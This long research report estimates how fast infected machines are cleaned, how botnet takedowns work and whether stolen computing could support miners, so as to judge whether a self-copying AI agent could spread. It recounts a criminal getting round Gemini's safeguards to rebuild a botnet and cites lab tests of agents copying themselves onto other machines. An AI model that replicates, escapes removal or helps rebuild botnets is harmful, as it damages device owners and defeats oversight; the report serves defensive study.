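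Kimwolf's operators were apparently already replacing its control system before the police operation in March. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the botnet's seventh version had been running since February, according to Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*. CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reports that two months after the takedown, the security company StormWall saw almost no change in attacks on Russia, and the United States and Brazil were still the two largest sources. StormWall sells protection against these attacks, so it has a commercial interest in reporting that they continue, but Cloudflare's second-quarter count is consistent with its finding.

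The second quarter might have been worse without the operation, but no comparable group of botnets was left alone, so there is no way to measure the difference. Still, three million devices remained available for use. Cloudflare names two new botnet variants that have appeared since.

### What makes a takedown last

Few takedowns have had their long-term results measured, and most accounts come from the organisations that carried them out. The largest operations also tend to combine arrests, simultaneous action and clean-up, so it is difficult to say how much each contributed.

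Kelihos is the clearest case for arresting botnet operators. Its main operator, Pyotr Levashov, had previously been behind two other botnets, Storm and Waledac, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*. Kelihos came back after the 2011 takedown and was still running when police arrested Levashov in 2017 as part of a later operation against it. For years, defenders had been taking down his botnets while he was free to build more. An arrest doesn't necessarily end a botnet either, because others may have access to the servers or a copy of the code.

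DNSChanger had a single point of control. It had changed the settings of more than 300,000 computers so that they relied on the criminals' servers. In late 2011, authorities physically seized those servers, and US prosecutors charged seven people. Nadji and colleagues describe the takedown as largely successful, unlike the McColo takedown, where each botnet's operator kept the domain names and could move elsewhere.

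**Simultaneous action.** If a botnet has several ways to receive orders, the operator can use any that survive to restore the others. Gameover Zeus, which defenders disrupted in 2014, had a peer-to-peer network of infected machines, fallback domains, and servers behind both. CrowdStrike explains that defenders had to disrupt the servers at the same time as the rest, or the operator could have regained control in the first few hours. Glassworm, which infected software developers' computers, had four channels designed to resist takedowns, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*. Plushcap's summary, also titled *Disrupting Glassworm*, reports that CrowdStrike, Google and the nonprofit Shadowserver Foundation cut all four at once on 26 May 2026.

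Operators fight back during these hours. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People's Republic of China* describes an operation against a botnet of more than 200,000 consumer devices, during which state-sponsored hackers tried unsuccessfully to stop the FBI.

**Cleaning the machines.** Defenders have to keep control of every address that the infected machines might contact until the malware is removed. A manufacturer can normally repair its devices with a software update, but defenders can't always count on that help. On 2 November 2026, Google announced that it had dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android television boxes. According to Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026), the boxes left the factory infected because their manufacturer, Videostrong, had built and operated the botnet for profit.

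Google cut its ties with Videostrong and took legal action against the domains and servers. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that experts involved expected the action to cut the botnet off from more than ten million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines. It is too early to know whether the botnet will stay cut off. People also keep bringing similar devices into their homes. A year earlier, Krebs (2025), in *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?*, described a different brand of box, sold through Walmart and Best Buy, that relays strangers' internet traffic, some of it criminal. Zhou and Freeman think a small self-replicating model might one day use off-brand television boxes, among other devices, so their continued sale matters for AI agents too.

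### An AI-assisted rebuild

On 23 March 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal used an AI agent to move a working botnet to a new control server, which was running six minutes after his first instruction. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* reconstructs the episode from the agent's logs. The criminal gave Google's Gemini instructions in Russian through a command-line tool, and the model did the coding and repairs. TrendAI, which sells security products, concludes that takedowns still work but are much less effective when attackers can rebuild faster than defenders respond.

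The six-minute figure is accurate but covers only the server. The botnet was eight computers at a dental clinic, and when the man came back from a break an hour and a half later, none of them had connected. The model found the fault after some more work, and all eight were back two hours and 40 minutes after the start. He had been away for more than half of that time, so a fully automatic system might have finished much sooner. He had also moved by choice, after security software began to block the old connections, and still controlled the old server, which he would have lost in a takedown.

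Building a server wasn't the slow part of most recoveries. The DDoS sites that police seized in May 2023 needed a median of only two hours to get from a new domain to a working site, with people doing the work. Cutting that to six minutes wouldn't have brought back their visitors. Speed matters more in a contest like the one over Gameover Zeus, where defenders needed a few hours in which the operator couldn't respond while they secured the rest of the network. An operator who can rebuild in minutes leaves defenders much less room for a mistake.

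In the logs, the man also asked the model whether it could build a program that would spread by itself and infect as many machines as possible. The model refused, although he had got round its safeguards for much of his other work. According to the logs, when he couldn't get past a refusal, he gave up and turned to something else.

### Populations with no server to seize

Sality, which researchers first observed in 2003, is the closest known botnet to a population without a centre. Its infected machines passed commands to one another, so losing any one server would not have cut them all off. Martin (2026), in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*, explains that an ordinary sinkhole therefore couldn't work. On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners cut the operator off from more than 15,000 machines by exploiting the network's own design. A CrowdStrike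 researcher called it the company's most complex botnet takeover to date.

Having no control server makes a botnet harder to take down, but not impossible. It helped that Sality's protocol had not changed. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that the operator couldn't release an improved version without splitting the botnet, so the machines were using the same protocol as 20 years earlier and every weakness in it was permanent. Defenders could study it for as long as they liked. They might not have that time against a population of AI agents that changed how its members communicated.

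The operation also left the infections in place. Sality attaches itself to other programs and spreads with them on shared drives and removable disks, without its operator's help. Cutting the operator's connection stops new orders and malicious downloads, but it doesn't change how fast the program copies itself or how fast people remove it. R is presumably unchanged since August. Lowering it requires cleaning the infected machines, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* says that Shadowserver is working with internet providers to find those machines and help their owners.

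Sality reached its twenty-third year, which suggests that R stayed close to 1 on average. If R had been much higher or lower for long, the population would have exploded or disappeared long before then. Sality also survived on very little money. CrowdStrike estimates that the operator's main scheme of the past eight years, stealing cryptocurrency payments, brought in at least $150,000, or about $19,000 a year. Other schemes and a later rise in the value of the stolen coins added to this. The network cost almost nothing to maintain, whereas a program that had to run a language model on every machine would cost more.

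WannaCry, a 2017 worm, did not need a control server to spread, and it was stopped by luck. Each new copy tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut itself down if it got an answer. A security researcher registered the address while studying the worm, without knowing that this would stop it. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the worst versions of WannaCry and NotPetya, another 2017 worm, could plausibly have caused damage on the order of $100 billion. Code Red's first outbreak also ended because of something its author had put in the code. Neither WannaCry nor Code Red is evidence that defenders could have pushed R below 1 themselves, so they should not count as successful takedowns when estimating how an AI agent would fare.

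The effect of a takedown on an AI agent depends largely on where the agent's decisions are made. An ordinary infected machine sits idle when it loses contact with its control server, because it has no orders to carry out. A file-only agent would also sit idle if it lost access to the model it calls, though the McColo problem applies here too, since the agent may be able to move to another supplier. A weight-carrying agent has its model with it, so a copy cut off from all the others would keep working and possibly keep copying itself, and taking down control servers would achieve little.

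Breaking communications could be enough in one case. In Crawley and Tanaka's example of collaborating agents, a group smaller than about 463 shrinks. If defenders split 5,000 of these agents into isolated groups of 400, every group would start to decline without anyone removing an agent. This works only if collaboration helps as much as the model assumes and the groups stay apart. Otherwise, defenders have to remove the copies from one machine after another, as they still have to do with Sality.

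## How fast are infected machines cleaned?

Measured removal rates range from about 0.1% of infected machines a day to several removals per machine per day. Part of this range reflects real differences between machines, such as a forgotten office PC and a camera that somebody unplugs every night. The rest comes from differences in what each study counted as a removal, so any comparison with the epidemic threshold has to account for those definitions.

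### Conficker, six years on

Conficker was a worm that began infecting Windows computers in November 2008. Early in 2009, a group of companies and researchers took control of the domain names that infected machines contacted for instructions, and the operators eventually abandoned the botnet. The worm could still spread, but nobody was improving it, so its later decline depended mainly on what the owners of infected machines did.

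*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) used sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to estimate how quickly infections disappeared in 62 countries. It counted addresses per hour instead of per week because some internet providers change a customer's address every day, which makes one machine look like several. In a typical country, the hourly count rose until around the end of 2010 and then fell by a steady percentage. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

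The median rate of decline was 0.9% a week, or 0.13% a day. At that rate, an infected population takes about 18 months to halve. Infections fell by 23% a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50% in the fastest.

This figure is the removal rate minus the rate of new infections, or 1/L − b in the earlier notation. Conficker was still infecting machines, and some companies were reinfected after cleaning theirs, so the true removal rate must have been higher than 0.13%. But the figure counts scrapped computers as cleaned, and hourly counts mostly miss computers that are rarely switched on. Replacement alone might explain the whole decline. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than Windows XP and Vista did, which suggests that people with infected machines were slower than average to upgrade.

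Several countries, including Germany, Australia and Japan, ran national clean-up campaigns that collected infection data, sent it to internet providers so that they could warn customers, and usually offered help through a website or call centre. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that Conficker infections fell faster in those countries (p = 0.54), though with so few campaigns to compare, the test could have missed a modest effect. Participants in Germany and the Netherlands confirmed that providers had received the Conficker data, but the providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Machines infected with Conficker were still vulnerable to other malware. About 15% of the addresses infected with Gameover Zeus in late 2014 also appeared in the Conficker logs (6% when matched day by day).

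Sality declined slowly too. CircleID reports Europol's estimate that the botnet had up to a million machines at its peak, and CrowdStrike found about 15,000 in 2026. If the peak came at the start, in 2003, the botnet shrank by an average of about 17% a year. A later peak would imply a faster decline.

People may remove an AI agent faster than they removed the Conficker worm. The agent would slow the machine down, whereas Conficker did almost nothing noticeable in its later years.

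### Devices that lose the infection when they restart

Mirai appeared in August 2016 and infected cameras, video recorders and home routers, which it used for DDoS attacks. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reports that it infected 64,500 devices in 20 hours and levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000. A new version raised the total to 600,000 in late November, and by the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000.

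Mirai infections fell sixfold in about 90 days, a rate of ln 6 / 90 = 0.02, or 2% a day, which is some 15 times Conficker's rate. This figure is also net of new infections, and it is an average across networks that fared very differently. Between September and February, infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network and by 90% on that of the Vietnamese provider VNPT, but rose on a few others. Antonakakis and colleagues take the steep falls as a sign that certain providers acted against Mirai. If so, much of the global decline came from decisions by a handful of companies rather than by millions of device owners.

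The net figure leaves out much of the turnover, because restarting a device removed Mirai from it. Herwig, Harvey and colleagues tracked individual infections in a similar botnet, Hajime, in *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet* (2019). They used each infected device's identifying key, which was normally replaced after a restart and reinfection. During ten days in March 2018, the median infection lasted 5.6 hours, or 0.23 days. At a constant rate, that means 0.693/0.23, or about three removals per machine per day, more than 2,000 times Conficker's net rate.

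Hajime's population nevertheless stayed at around 40,000, because new infections replaced the lost ones just as quickly. Many of them were presumably reinfections of the same devices. The three-a-day figure is probably somewhat too high, since a key that the researchers saw only once counted as an infection of zero length. But even a correct figure would be little help in judging whether the botnet was shrinking, because a restart ends an infection but leaves the device as vulnerable as before. If L measures the time until a restart, b has to include every reinfection of the same device, and for Hajime in that period the two balanced, giving R = 1.

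### Cutting customers off until they act

Besides sending a warning, an internet provider can restrict an infected customer's connection, which stops the device from infecting others and gives the customer a strong reason to deal with the infection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) tested this between November 2017 and April 2018 on 123 customers of a European provider who had Mirai infections.

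The researchers randomly assigned the customers to three groups. The provider quarantined 40 of them, limiting them to 41 approved sites and a page of advice, and emailed the same advice to another 40. It told the remaining 43 nothing for 14 days. The researchers kept watching for another three weeks, and if an infection reappeared, they counted the customer as never having been clean. They also tracked the provider's business customers and the customers of its cheaper brand, who got no warnings.

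| Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection | Daily removal rate, from the median | Daily removal rate, from the 14-day figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantined | 92% | 26 hours | 64% | 18% |
| Emailed | 77% | 74 hours | 22% | 10% |
| Told nothing | 74% | 66 hours | 25% | 10% |
| Cheaper brand, told nothing | 74% | 51 hours | 33% | 10% |
| Business, told nothing | 58% | 198 hours | 8% | 6% |

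(The last two columns convert the study's results to continuous rates, like the 23% in the earlier threshold example.)

In the group that received no notification, half the infections had ended after 2.75 days, which implies a removal rate of 0.25 per day (0.693/2.75) if the rate is constant. But 26% remained after 14 days, which implies a rate of only 0.096 per day (−ln(0.26)/14). The two estimates differ because the easy cases ended first. About 37% of the infections disappeared within an hour, while others lasted for weeks.

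Email made no measurable difference to cleanup, and half of the emailed customers interviewed later didn't remember getting a message. Quarantine helped (p = 0.036), even though many people misunderstood the problem. About a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera, but around 40% also disconnected a device.

The devices that stay infected longest matter most for the threshold, because R depends on the mean lifetime of an infection, not the median. In the group that heard nothing, half the devices were still infected at 2.75 days, 40% at five days and 26% at 14. Even if all the remaining devices had been cleaned on day 14, the mean would be at least 2.75 × 0.5 + 2.25 × 0.4 + 9 × 0.26, or 4.6 days. An agent whose population would double every three days without removal dies out only if copies last less than 4.3 days on average,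 so it would narrowly survive here. Using the median of 2.75 days instead of the mean would lead to the wrong conclusion that it dies out.

For quarantined customers, the mean time infected over the same 14 days was between 1.7 and 4.1 days. Including the last 8% would raise that mean, but quarantine could plausibly have pushed such an agent below the threshold. Both results are uncertain because each group had only about 40 customers. Most of these devices also couldn't run a language model, so the rates apply to a weight-carrying agent only by analogy.

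Reinfection was surprisingly rare among the provider's customers. In the laboratory, Çetin and colleagues put seven vulnerable devices back online after a restart, and six caught Mirai again, in average times of two to 47 minutes. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five showed another infection in the following five months. Disconnected devices explain some of this, but most infections in the group that wasn't notified also didn't return for at least three weeks. The researchers looked for an explanation and didn't find a satisfactory one. Without one, it would be unwise to assume that other malware would return as rarely.

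Quarantine also works only on infections that the provider knows about. This provider relied on daily reports from the Shadowserver Foundation. On a typical day, those reports listed about a tenth of the infected addresses that a more sensitive detector found. If the provider never learned of the other nine tenths, quarantining everyone listed would raise the share clean after two weeks from 74% to about 76%.

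The clean-up also burdens the provider. Roughly half of the quarantined customers contacted its help desk, and some who ran small businesses from home complained of lost income. In an earlier study, Çetin, Altena and colleagues counted 1,736 quarantines of 1,208 customers between April and October 2017, so some customers were quarantined more than once.

### Offices and cloud servers

Business customers were the slowest to get rid of Mirai, with a median infection of more than eight days. They probably restart equipment less often because they need it to stay on. Their infected devices included routers, security cameras and videoconferencing hardware, which an IT department may not watch as closely as it watches PCs. IBM's work in the 1990s found that central reporting and response was very effective against viruses on office computers, so the trial's result shouldn't be taken as the cleanup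 rate for offices in general.

There is a little more evidence from Conficker, but it is mixed. In the Netherlands, the share of Conficker infections on consumer internet connections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013, so those machines were being cleaned faster than machines on business and other networks. The share changed much less in the other countries that Asghari and colleagues list.

These records include few cloud servers. Of the Mirai addresses that Çetin and colleagues counted between 2016 and 2018, 0.22% were on hosting companies' networks and 88% were on home broadband. Mirai targeted household equipment, so the small share doesn't show how quickly hosting companies clean up. A hosting company can switch off a rented server without waiting for the customer, and the later section on cloud hosts covers how soon companies do so.

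Cleanup may also depend on the type of household device. In the trial, about half of the infected cameras and video recorders still had Mirai after two weeks, compared with about 20% of routers and storage drives, but the sample was too small to rule out chance.

### Removal by court order

Police can sometimes clean machines without waiting for their owners. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* describes the removal of PlugX, malware that hackers working for the Chinese government had used to steal information. Most owners didn't know their machines were infected, despite published warnings from security researchers. The FBI obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024 and had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 U.S. computers and networks by the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025.

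The legal basis for such operations is Rule 41(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. According to an FBI affidavit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, the rule lets a judge in a district connected with the crime authorise, under certain conditions, remote searches of computers outside that district and the seizure or copying of data on them. Without it, investigators might need a separate warrant in each district where a machine was infected. The PlugX warrants covered only machines in the United States, and French police led the wider international operation.

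Other operations have been of similar size or smaller. In January 2024, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed the KV Botnet malware from hundreds of home and small-office routers, mostly Cisco and Netgear models that were no longer supported, according to Ars Technica's *Chinese malware removed from SOHO routers after FBI issues covert commands* (2024). In April 2026, Operation Masquerade reset routers that Russian military intelligence had hijacked in more than 23 US states. iTnews' *FBI remotely patched privately-owned routers to evict Russian GRU spies* puts the number in the thousands.

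In August 2023, the FBI deleted the Qakbot botnet's malware from victims' computers. The much larger figure of 700,000 reported for Qakbot counts infections in the operators' own records over four years, not machines cleaned, according to Shadowserver's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023).

Remote cleaning may not last on routers that no longer get updates. In *Justice Department Conducts Court-Authorized Disruption of DNS Hijacking Network*, the U.S. Department of Justice says that owners can undo the Masquerade changes with a factory reset, and it advises them to replace unsupported models. In a 2024 operation against the Moobot botnet, the department likewise blocked remote access to routers only as a stopgap until owners could secure them.

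Police also need a reliable way to remove the program. The French security company Sekoia.io found that the PlugX malware would accept a command to delete itself, and the FBI checked that the command did no other damage before using it. For an AI agent, police would have to find or build an equivalent and test it on each type of machine.

Nine warrants in about five months is one every two and a half weeks. A population that doubled every three days would grow roughly fiftyfold between warrants, so each round of removals would have to eliminate about 98% of the copies to keep the number level.

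## Did stolen computing power pay for cryptocurrency miners?

A thief who hijacks a computer to mine cryptocurrency must recover the cost of hijacking it before the owner removes the mining software. Many did, but few earned much. Cryptojacking brought in tens of millions of dollars between 2014 and 2019, and most of that went to a handful of operations. It was profitable only because the victims paid for the electricity.

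### Free electricity

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin keeps a public record of payments, which miners extend one block at a time. To add a block, a miner must find a number that gives a suitable result when combined with the new payments in a fixed formula. Nobody knows a shortcut, so miners guess, and whoever succeeds first receives newly created coins. Huang (2017), in *Using Crypto-currencies to Measure Financial Activities and Uncover Potential Identities*, calculates that a desktop PC making ten million guesses a second would have needed more than 100,000 centuries to find one Bitcoin block at the difficulty of August 2017. Miners therefore join pools, which share the rewards in proportion to the work each member does, so a slow computer earns a very small but steady income.

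At the end of November 2013, a low-end PC earned about 0.3 cents a day from mining Bitcoin. Under Huang's assumptions of 30 watts and ten cents per kilowatt-hour, it used 7.2 cents of electricity a day, so its owner would have spent over 20 times what it earned. A thief didn't pay for the electricity and could buy access to infected PCs in Asia for $5 to $10 per thousand, or half a cent to one cent each.

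This gives an economic version of the reproduction number. If a machine earns e cents a day, lasts L days, and costs c cents to replace, it earns enough to buy eL/c new ones. An operation funded only by mining shrinks when that number is below 1. Huang guesses from spikes in activity that an infection typically lasted about a week, which gives a value between 2 and 4 even at the low income of late 2013. This estimate ignores the cost of servers and programmers. A thief needed each machine to earn only about 0.1 cents a day to break even, while an honest miner with the same PC needed 7.2 cents.

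### Ten Bitcoin operations

*Botcoin*, a 2014 study by Huang and nine colleagues that is reprinted in Huang's thesis, was the first to measure income from mining with stolen computing power. According to Patringenaru's *Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin* (2014), the researchers examined more than 2,000 pieces of mining malware and extracted the account names under which the programs mined. Some pool operators told them which Bitcoin addresses received the money. They could then read the payments from the public record, counting only those that came from mining.

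The ten operations earned at least 4,500 bitcoin in 2012 and 2013, worth about $118,000 at the time. That was little compared with spam and click fraud, which were bringing in millions. ZeroAccess, one of the largest botnets of the period, made about $8,300 from the one mining account the researchers could trace.

The income per machine was also falling. Companies had begun to sell chips that only mined Bitcoin, and as these joined the network, each guess by an ordinary PC was worth less. By November 2013, a given amount of computation earned less than ever, even though the price of a bitcoin had risen above $1,100.

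Huang distinguishes botnets that mining alone could pay for from those where mining was worthwhile only as a sideline. Until early 2013, a low-end PC earned more than a cent a day, enough to justify buying infected machines just to mine. After that, mining mainly suited criminals who already had a botnet for another purpose, because the processors were otherwise idle and the extra cost was close to zero. A fall in income could therefore make mining unprofitable for newcomers while owners of established botnets still made a small profit from it.

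### Monero and the few campaigns that got rich

Monero, a cryptocurrency launched in 2014, made ordinary computers useful for mining again. Its mining formula needs memory as well as processing power, which removes most of the advantage of specialised chips. Monero also hides who pays whom, so the *Botcoin* method of reading payments from the public record doesn't work on it.

In *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem*, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) estimated criminals' earnings from the payment records that many mining pools publish for each account. They started with 4.5 million malware samples, found about 1.2 million connected with mining, and grouped those that shared accounts or infrastructure into campaigns. They could trace payments to 2,235 Monero campaigns, which had earned about 741,000 coins, or more than 4% of all Monero in circulation. These coins were worth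 roughly $58 million at the exchange rates of the time. The true total was probably higher, because one pool that criminals often used does not publish its payments.

Ten campaigns earned 60% of the coins, and one of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, earned 22%, worth about $20 million. 90% of campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each, or less than about $5,400 at the study's average exchange rate. (The share is 99% in the study's text but 90% in its table.) A ready-made Monero miner sold for $35 on average, and this low price may explain why so many people tried illicit mining and earned so little.

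Miners' earnings depended as much on timing as on computing power. One campaign mined about 33,000 coins, worth $53,000 when the pools paid them out, while another mined about 22,500, worth $5 million at payout. Neither figure shows what the criminals received, because nobody knows when they sold.

The data also allow a rough estimate of what one infected machine earned. A pool operator told the researchers that two of Freebuf's accounts had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. Together they had earned about 1,650 coins, or around $7 per address at the average exchange rate. An address isn't the same as a machine, but this suggests that a hijacked computer earned dollars rather than hundreds of dollars over its whole time in the campaign.

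### When Monero changed its formula

Monero's developers periodically changed its mining formula to make specialised chips obsolete. Honest miners only had to install an update after each change, but criminals had to update every infected machine. Those who had paid a botnet's owner to install the miner had to pay again. Until a machine was updated, it kept working but earned nothing, because the network rejected its answers.

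The changes therefore tested the economic threshold. Each one cut a campaign's income to zero, and the operator had to decide whether future earnings would justify an update. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil followed three of the changes, on 6 April 2018, 18 October 2018 and 9 March 2019.

| Coins earned by the campaign | Number of campaigns | Active after April 2018 | Active after October 2018 | Active after March 2019 |
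|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 2,013 | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 154 | 58% | 27% | 13% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 53 | 49% | 19% | 6% |
| Over 10,000 | 15 | 33% | 33% | 13% |
| All | 2,235 | 28% | 11% | 4% |

The study reports that about 72% of campaigns had ceased after the first of the three changes, 89% after the second and 96% after the third. These figures are cumulative, so their rise does not mean that each change stopped a larger share of the remaining campaigns than the one before. The number of active campaigns fell by about 61% between the April and October counts, and by about 67% between October and March.

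Even the corrected figures overstate the effect. The 72% includes campaigns that had ended before April 2018 for other reasons, and about 63% of all campaigns lasted less than a year. The coin's price also fell, from about $250 in early May 2018 to an average of about $92 between August and December. The data end only weeks after the March change, so some operators may simply have been slow to update.

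The ten richest campaigns provide better evidence because the study gives the month each one stopped. Five stopped in April 2018, the month of the first change. Some had been running since 2014. Neither ordinary turnover nor a gradual fall in price would explain why so many ended in the same month.

Campaigns that had earned more were generally more likely to survive. One would expect this if an update costs about the same for small and large campaigns, but campaigns may also have earned more because they survived longer. New campaigns soon joined the survivors. Of the campaigns that began in 2018, 21 earned more than 100 coins, and 12 of those were still active in April 2019.

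Banning individual accounts had less effect. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported Freebuf's accounts to the largest pools. The pools banned two of them in October 2018, and the operator moved to another pool. Freebuf's income fell considerably, but the formula change came in the same month. The operator of a second campaign, USA-138, also changed pools after a ban, and that campaign survived the formula change too. In the Bitcoin years, one botnet, which earned about $362, responded to a ban by flooding the pool with traffic until the pool's operator gave in.

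When a campaign lost its income, its software stayed on the victims' machines. A miner that nobody updated kept using the victim's processor without earning anything, much as Conficker stayed on machines after its operators had left. Where the changes worked, they worked because people gave up. An AI agent that runs on stolen machines and has nothing to pay for would not have to decide whether to continue without income.

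### The end of Coinhive

Coinhive, a German company, launched a service in 2017 that let websites mine Monero on their visitors' computers while a page was open. It kept 30% of the proceeds. The company offered the service as an alternative to advertising, but many sites didn't ask their visitors for permission, and criminals added the code to sites they had hacked. A US attorney general had already objected to mining without consent in a case against another developer, which was settled in 2015.

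Bijmans, Booij and Doerr (2019), in *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich*, visited 48.9 million websites, about a fifth of the internet, and found mining without clear consent on 5,190 of them (0.011%). In a separate search, they identified 204 campaigns that each controlled a group of sites, the largest with 987. The biggest campaigns mostly spread through compromised website software such as WordPress add-ons, and site owners had set up comparatively few of them. A likely reason is that owners who chose mining gave up advertising income, while hackers did not. An earlier study cited in the paper found that advertisements earned more than five times as much as mining unless a visitor stayed on the site for over 5.3 minutes.

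On 26 February 2019, Coinhive announced that it would close, citing falls in the computing power it received and in Monero's price. Mining stopped working on 8 March, and the service went offline at the end of April. Coinhive had been on 49% of the mining sites in the large survey, so the closure disabled about half of them at once. Until 5 May, Bijmans and colleagues kept checking the mining sites they already knew about, and few replaced Coinhive. Installations of two rivals, CoinImp and Cryptoloot, rose slightly, but only after Coinhive's files disappeared and pages began to show errors. Malwarebytes' *Cryptojacking in the post-Coinhive era* (2019) also found CoinImp still in use on file-sharing sites that May.

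Bijmans and colleagues take the slow response as a sign that most site owners hadn't installed the miners themselves. Low income may explain the slow response equally well, because even hackers who remembered the sites had little reason to return for a fraction of what they had earned before.

Website mining had mostly collapsed before Coinhive closed. Of 1,735 sites that other researchers had found mining in March 2018, about 85% had stopped by January 2019, a decline of about 0.6% a day. This was faster than Conficker's 0.13% but slower than Mirai's 2%. Traffic to all the mining services had also been falling since the summer of 2018, so Coinhive's closure looks more like a result of falling income than the cause of the decline. Counting the sites that used Coinhive also overstates how much mining its closure removed, because CoinImp had handled more traffic than Coinhive since April 2018.

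Criminals reached far more people through hacked routers, which added mining code to the web pages that passed through them. A thesis from Delft University of Technology, *Inadvertently Making Cybercriminals Rich*, tracked this for ten months and counted 1.4 million infected MikroTik routers, about 70% of those in use. At the peak, more than 440,000 were infected at once. Half were patched within 18 days, but 30% of infections lasted more than 50 days, so the mean was at least 18.6 days (18 × 0.5 + 32 × 0.3). This is over four times the 4.3-day limit for the agent in the earlier example. A router couldn't run such an agent, but a widespread and well-publicised infection can last this long on equipment that people rarely check. By May 2019, Malwarebytes found far fewer routers mining.

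### Mining on somebody else's cloud account

A thief who hijacks a cloud account can use large servers and leave the victim with the bill. ADMIN Magazine's *Cryptominers Target Cloud Infrastructure* (2023) cites a September 2022 Google report that found 65% of compromised cloud accounts had been used to mine cryptocurrency. Sysdig, a cloud security company, found miners in 36% of the malicious software packages it identified on Docker Hub, a public library from which many companies install programs on their servers.

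Sysdig's *The Real Cost of Cryptomining* (Lang, 2022) also estimates that one criminal group, TeamTNT, earned just over $8,100 and cost its victims more than $430,000 in extra cloud bills, or $53 for every dollar earned. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make*, the estimate is based on one campaign on more than 10,000 machines and on ten cryptocurrency accounts. The group may have had other accounts that Sysdig missed, and if those held another $8,100, the ratio would halve. On the published figures, the average machine earned the group about 80 cents and cost its owner about $43.

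| Operation | Income | Cost to victims | Cost per dollar of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroAccess, Bitcoin on PCs | $8,300 | $19,700 in electricity | $2.40 |
| BMControl, Bitcoin on PCs | $46,300 | $65,000 in electricity | $1.40 |
| TeamTNT, cloud servers | $8,100 | $430,000 in cloud bills | $53 |

(The first two rows are Huang's estimates, which assume a year of mining at a constant speed.)

The ratio is so much higher in the cloud mainly because it counts the full price of using a server, including the provider's profit. For infected PCs it counts only the extra electricity, since the owners had already bought the hardware. The $53 figure means, roughly, that somebody who rented the same servers honestly would have got back about two cents for each dollar spent. An AI agent that had to pay for its machines could not have supported itself this way.

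The bill also gives the victim a reason to investigate. Trend Micro's *Probing the Activities of Cloud-Based Cryptocurrency-Mining Groups* describes how the security company ran a Monero miner on one of its own servers. Processor use rose from 13% to 100%, which would have raised the monthly cost from $20 to $130. A company with hundreds of servers would probably notice such an increase sooner than a household would notice a few extra cents a day on its electricity bill. The later section on cloud hosts covers how long detection takes in practice. Thieves can now also use a stolen account to run AI models or sell access to them, so an account can be worth more than the income from mining on it.

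### Why a language model is harder to host than a miner

Each guess in mining is independent of the others, so a pool can give each member a separate range of numbers to try, and the members never need to exchange results with one another. A computer at half the speed earns half as much, which is why criminals could profit from millions of old and mismatched machines.

A language model can't be divided as easily as mining can. A machine with half the memory that the weights need either can't run the model or has to share the work with other machines, and they then have to pass intermediate results back and forth for every fragment of text. Most of the computers in the cryptojacking record would have been useless to an agent that carries its own weights. The MikroTik routers didn't even do the mining themselves, since it ran on the computers connected to them.

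The average income per machine also understates the demand for suitable machines. In Huang's figures, a top graphics card could make 500 million guesses a second, compared with four million for a low-end PC, so it earned about 125 times as much. Language models also run best on graphics cards. An agent would therefore want the small minority of machines that were worth most to other thieves and whose owners had most reason to notice unauthorized use.

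Miners also need no customers or reputation, because the network pays for any correct answer, whoever supplies it. An agent that used a stolen processor to produce text with a language model would still have to find someone willing to pay for that text.

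## How far have AI agents got in copying themselves?

In laboratory tests, AI agents have broken into weakly protected computers, installed working models on them, and started copies that did the same to other machines. Success rates have risen quickly. In one set of tests, a leading model released in May 2025 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and a version released nine months later succeeded in 81%. None of the tests measured R, because nobody was trying to remove the copies.

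In R = bL, the copying rate b is the number of attempts a copy makes per day multiplied by the share that succeed. Nearly every experiment measures that share, but none measures L. Some also show how long an attempt takes, which limits how many a copy can make per day.

### When the agent already has access

The simplest kind of test gives the agent access to a second machine, so it doesn't have to break in. Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai ran one for *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked each of 32 AI systems to set up a running copy of itself on a second device. The "device" was a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer, on the same physical server. The agents had to log in, move the weights and the agent software across, install whatever was missing and start everything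 up, all without step-by-step instructions. A trial succeeded if the new model and the new agent both answered queries.

Eleven of the 32 systems copied themselves in at least one of their ten trials. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. A few of the other 21 systems may also have been capable of copying themselves, because a system that succeeds one time in ten on average has a 35% chance of failing all ten trials.

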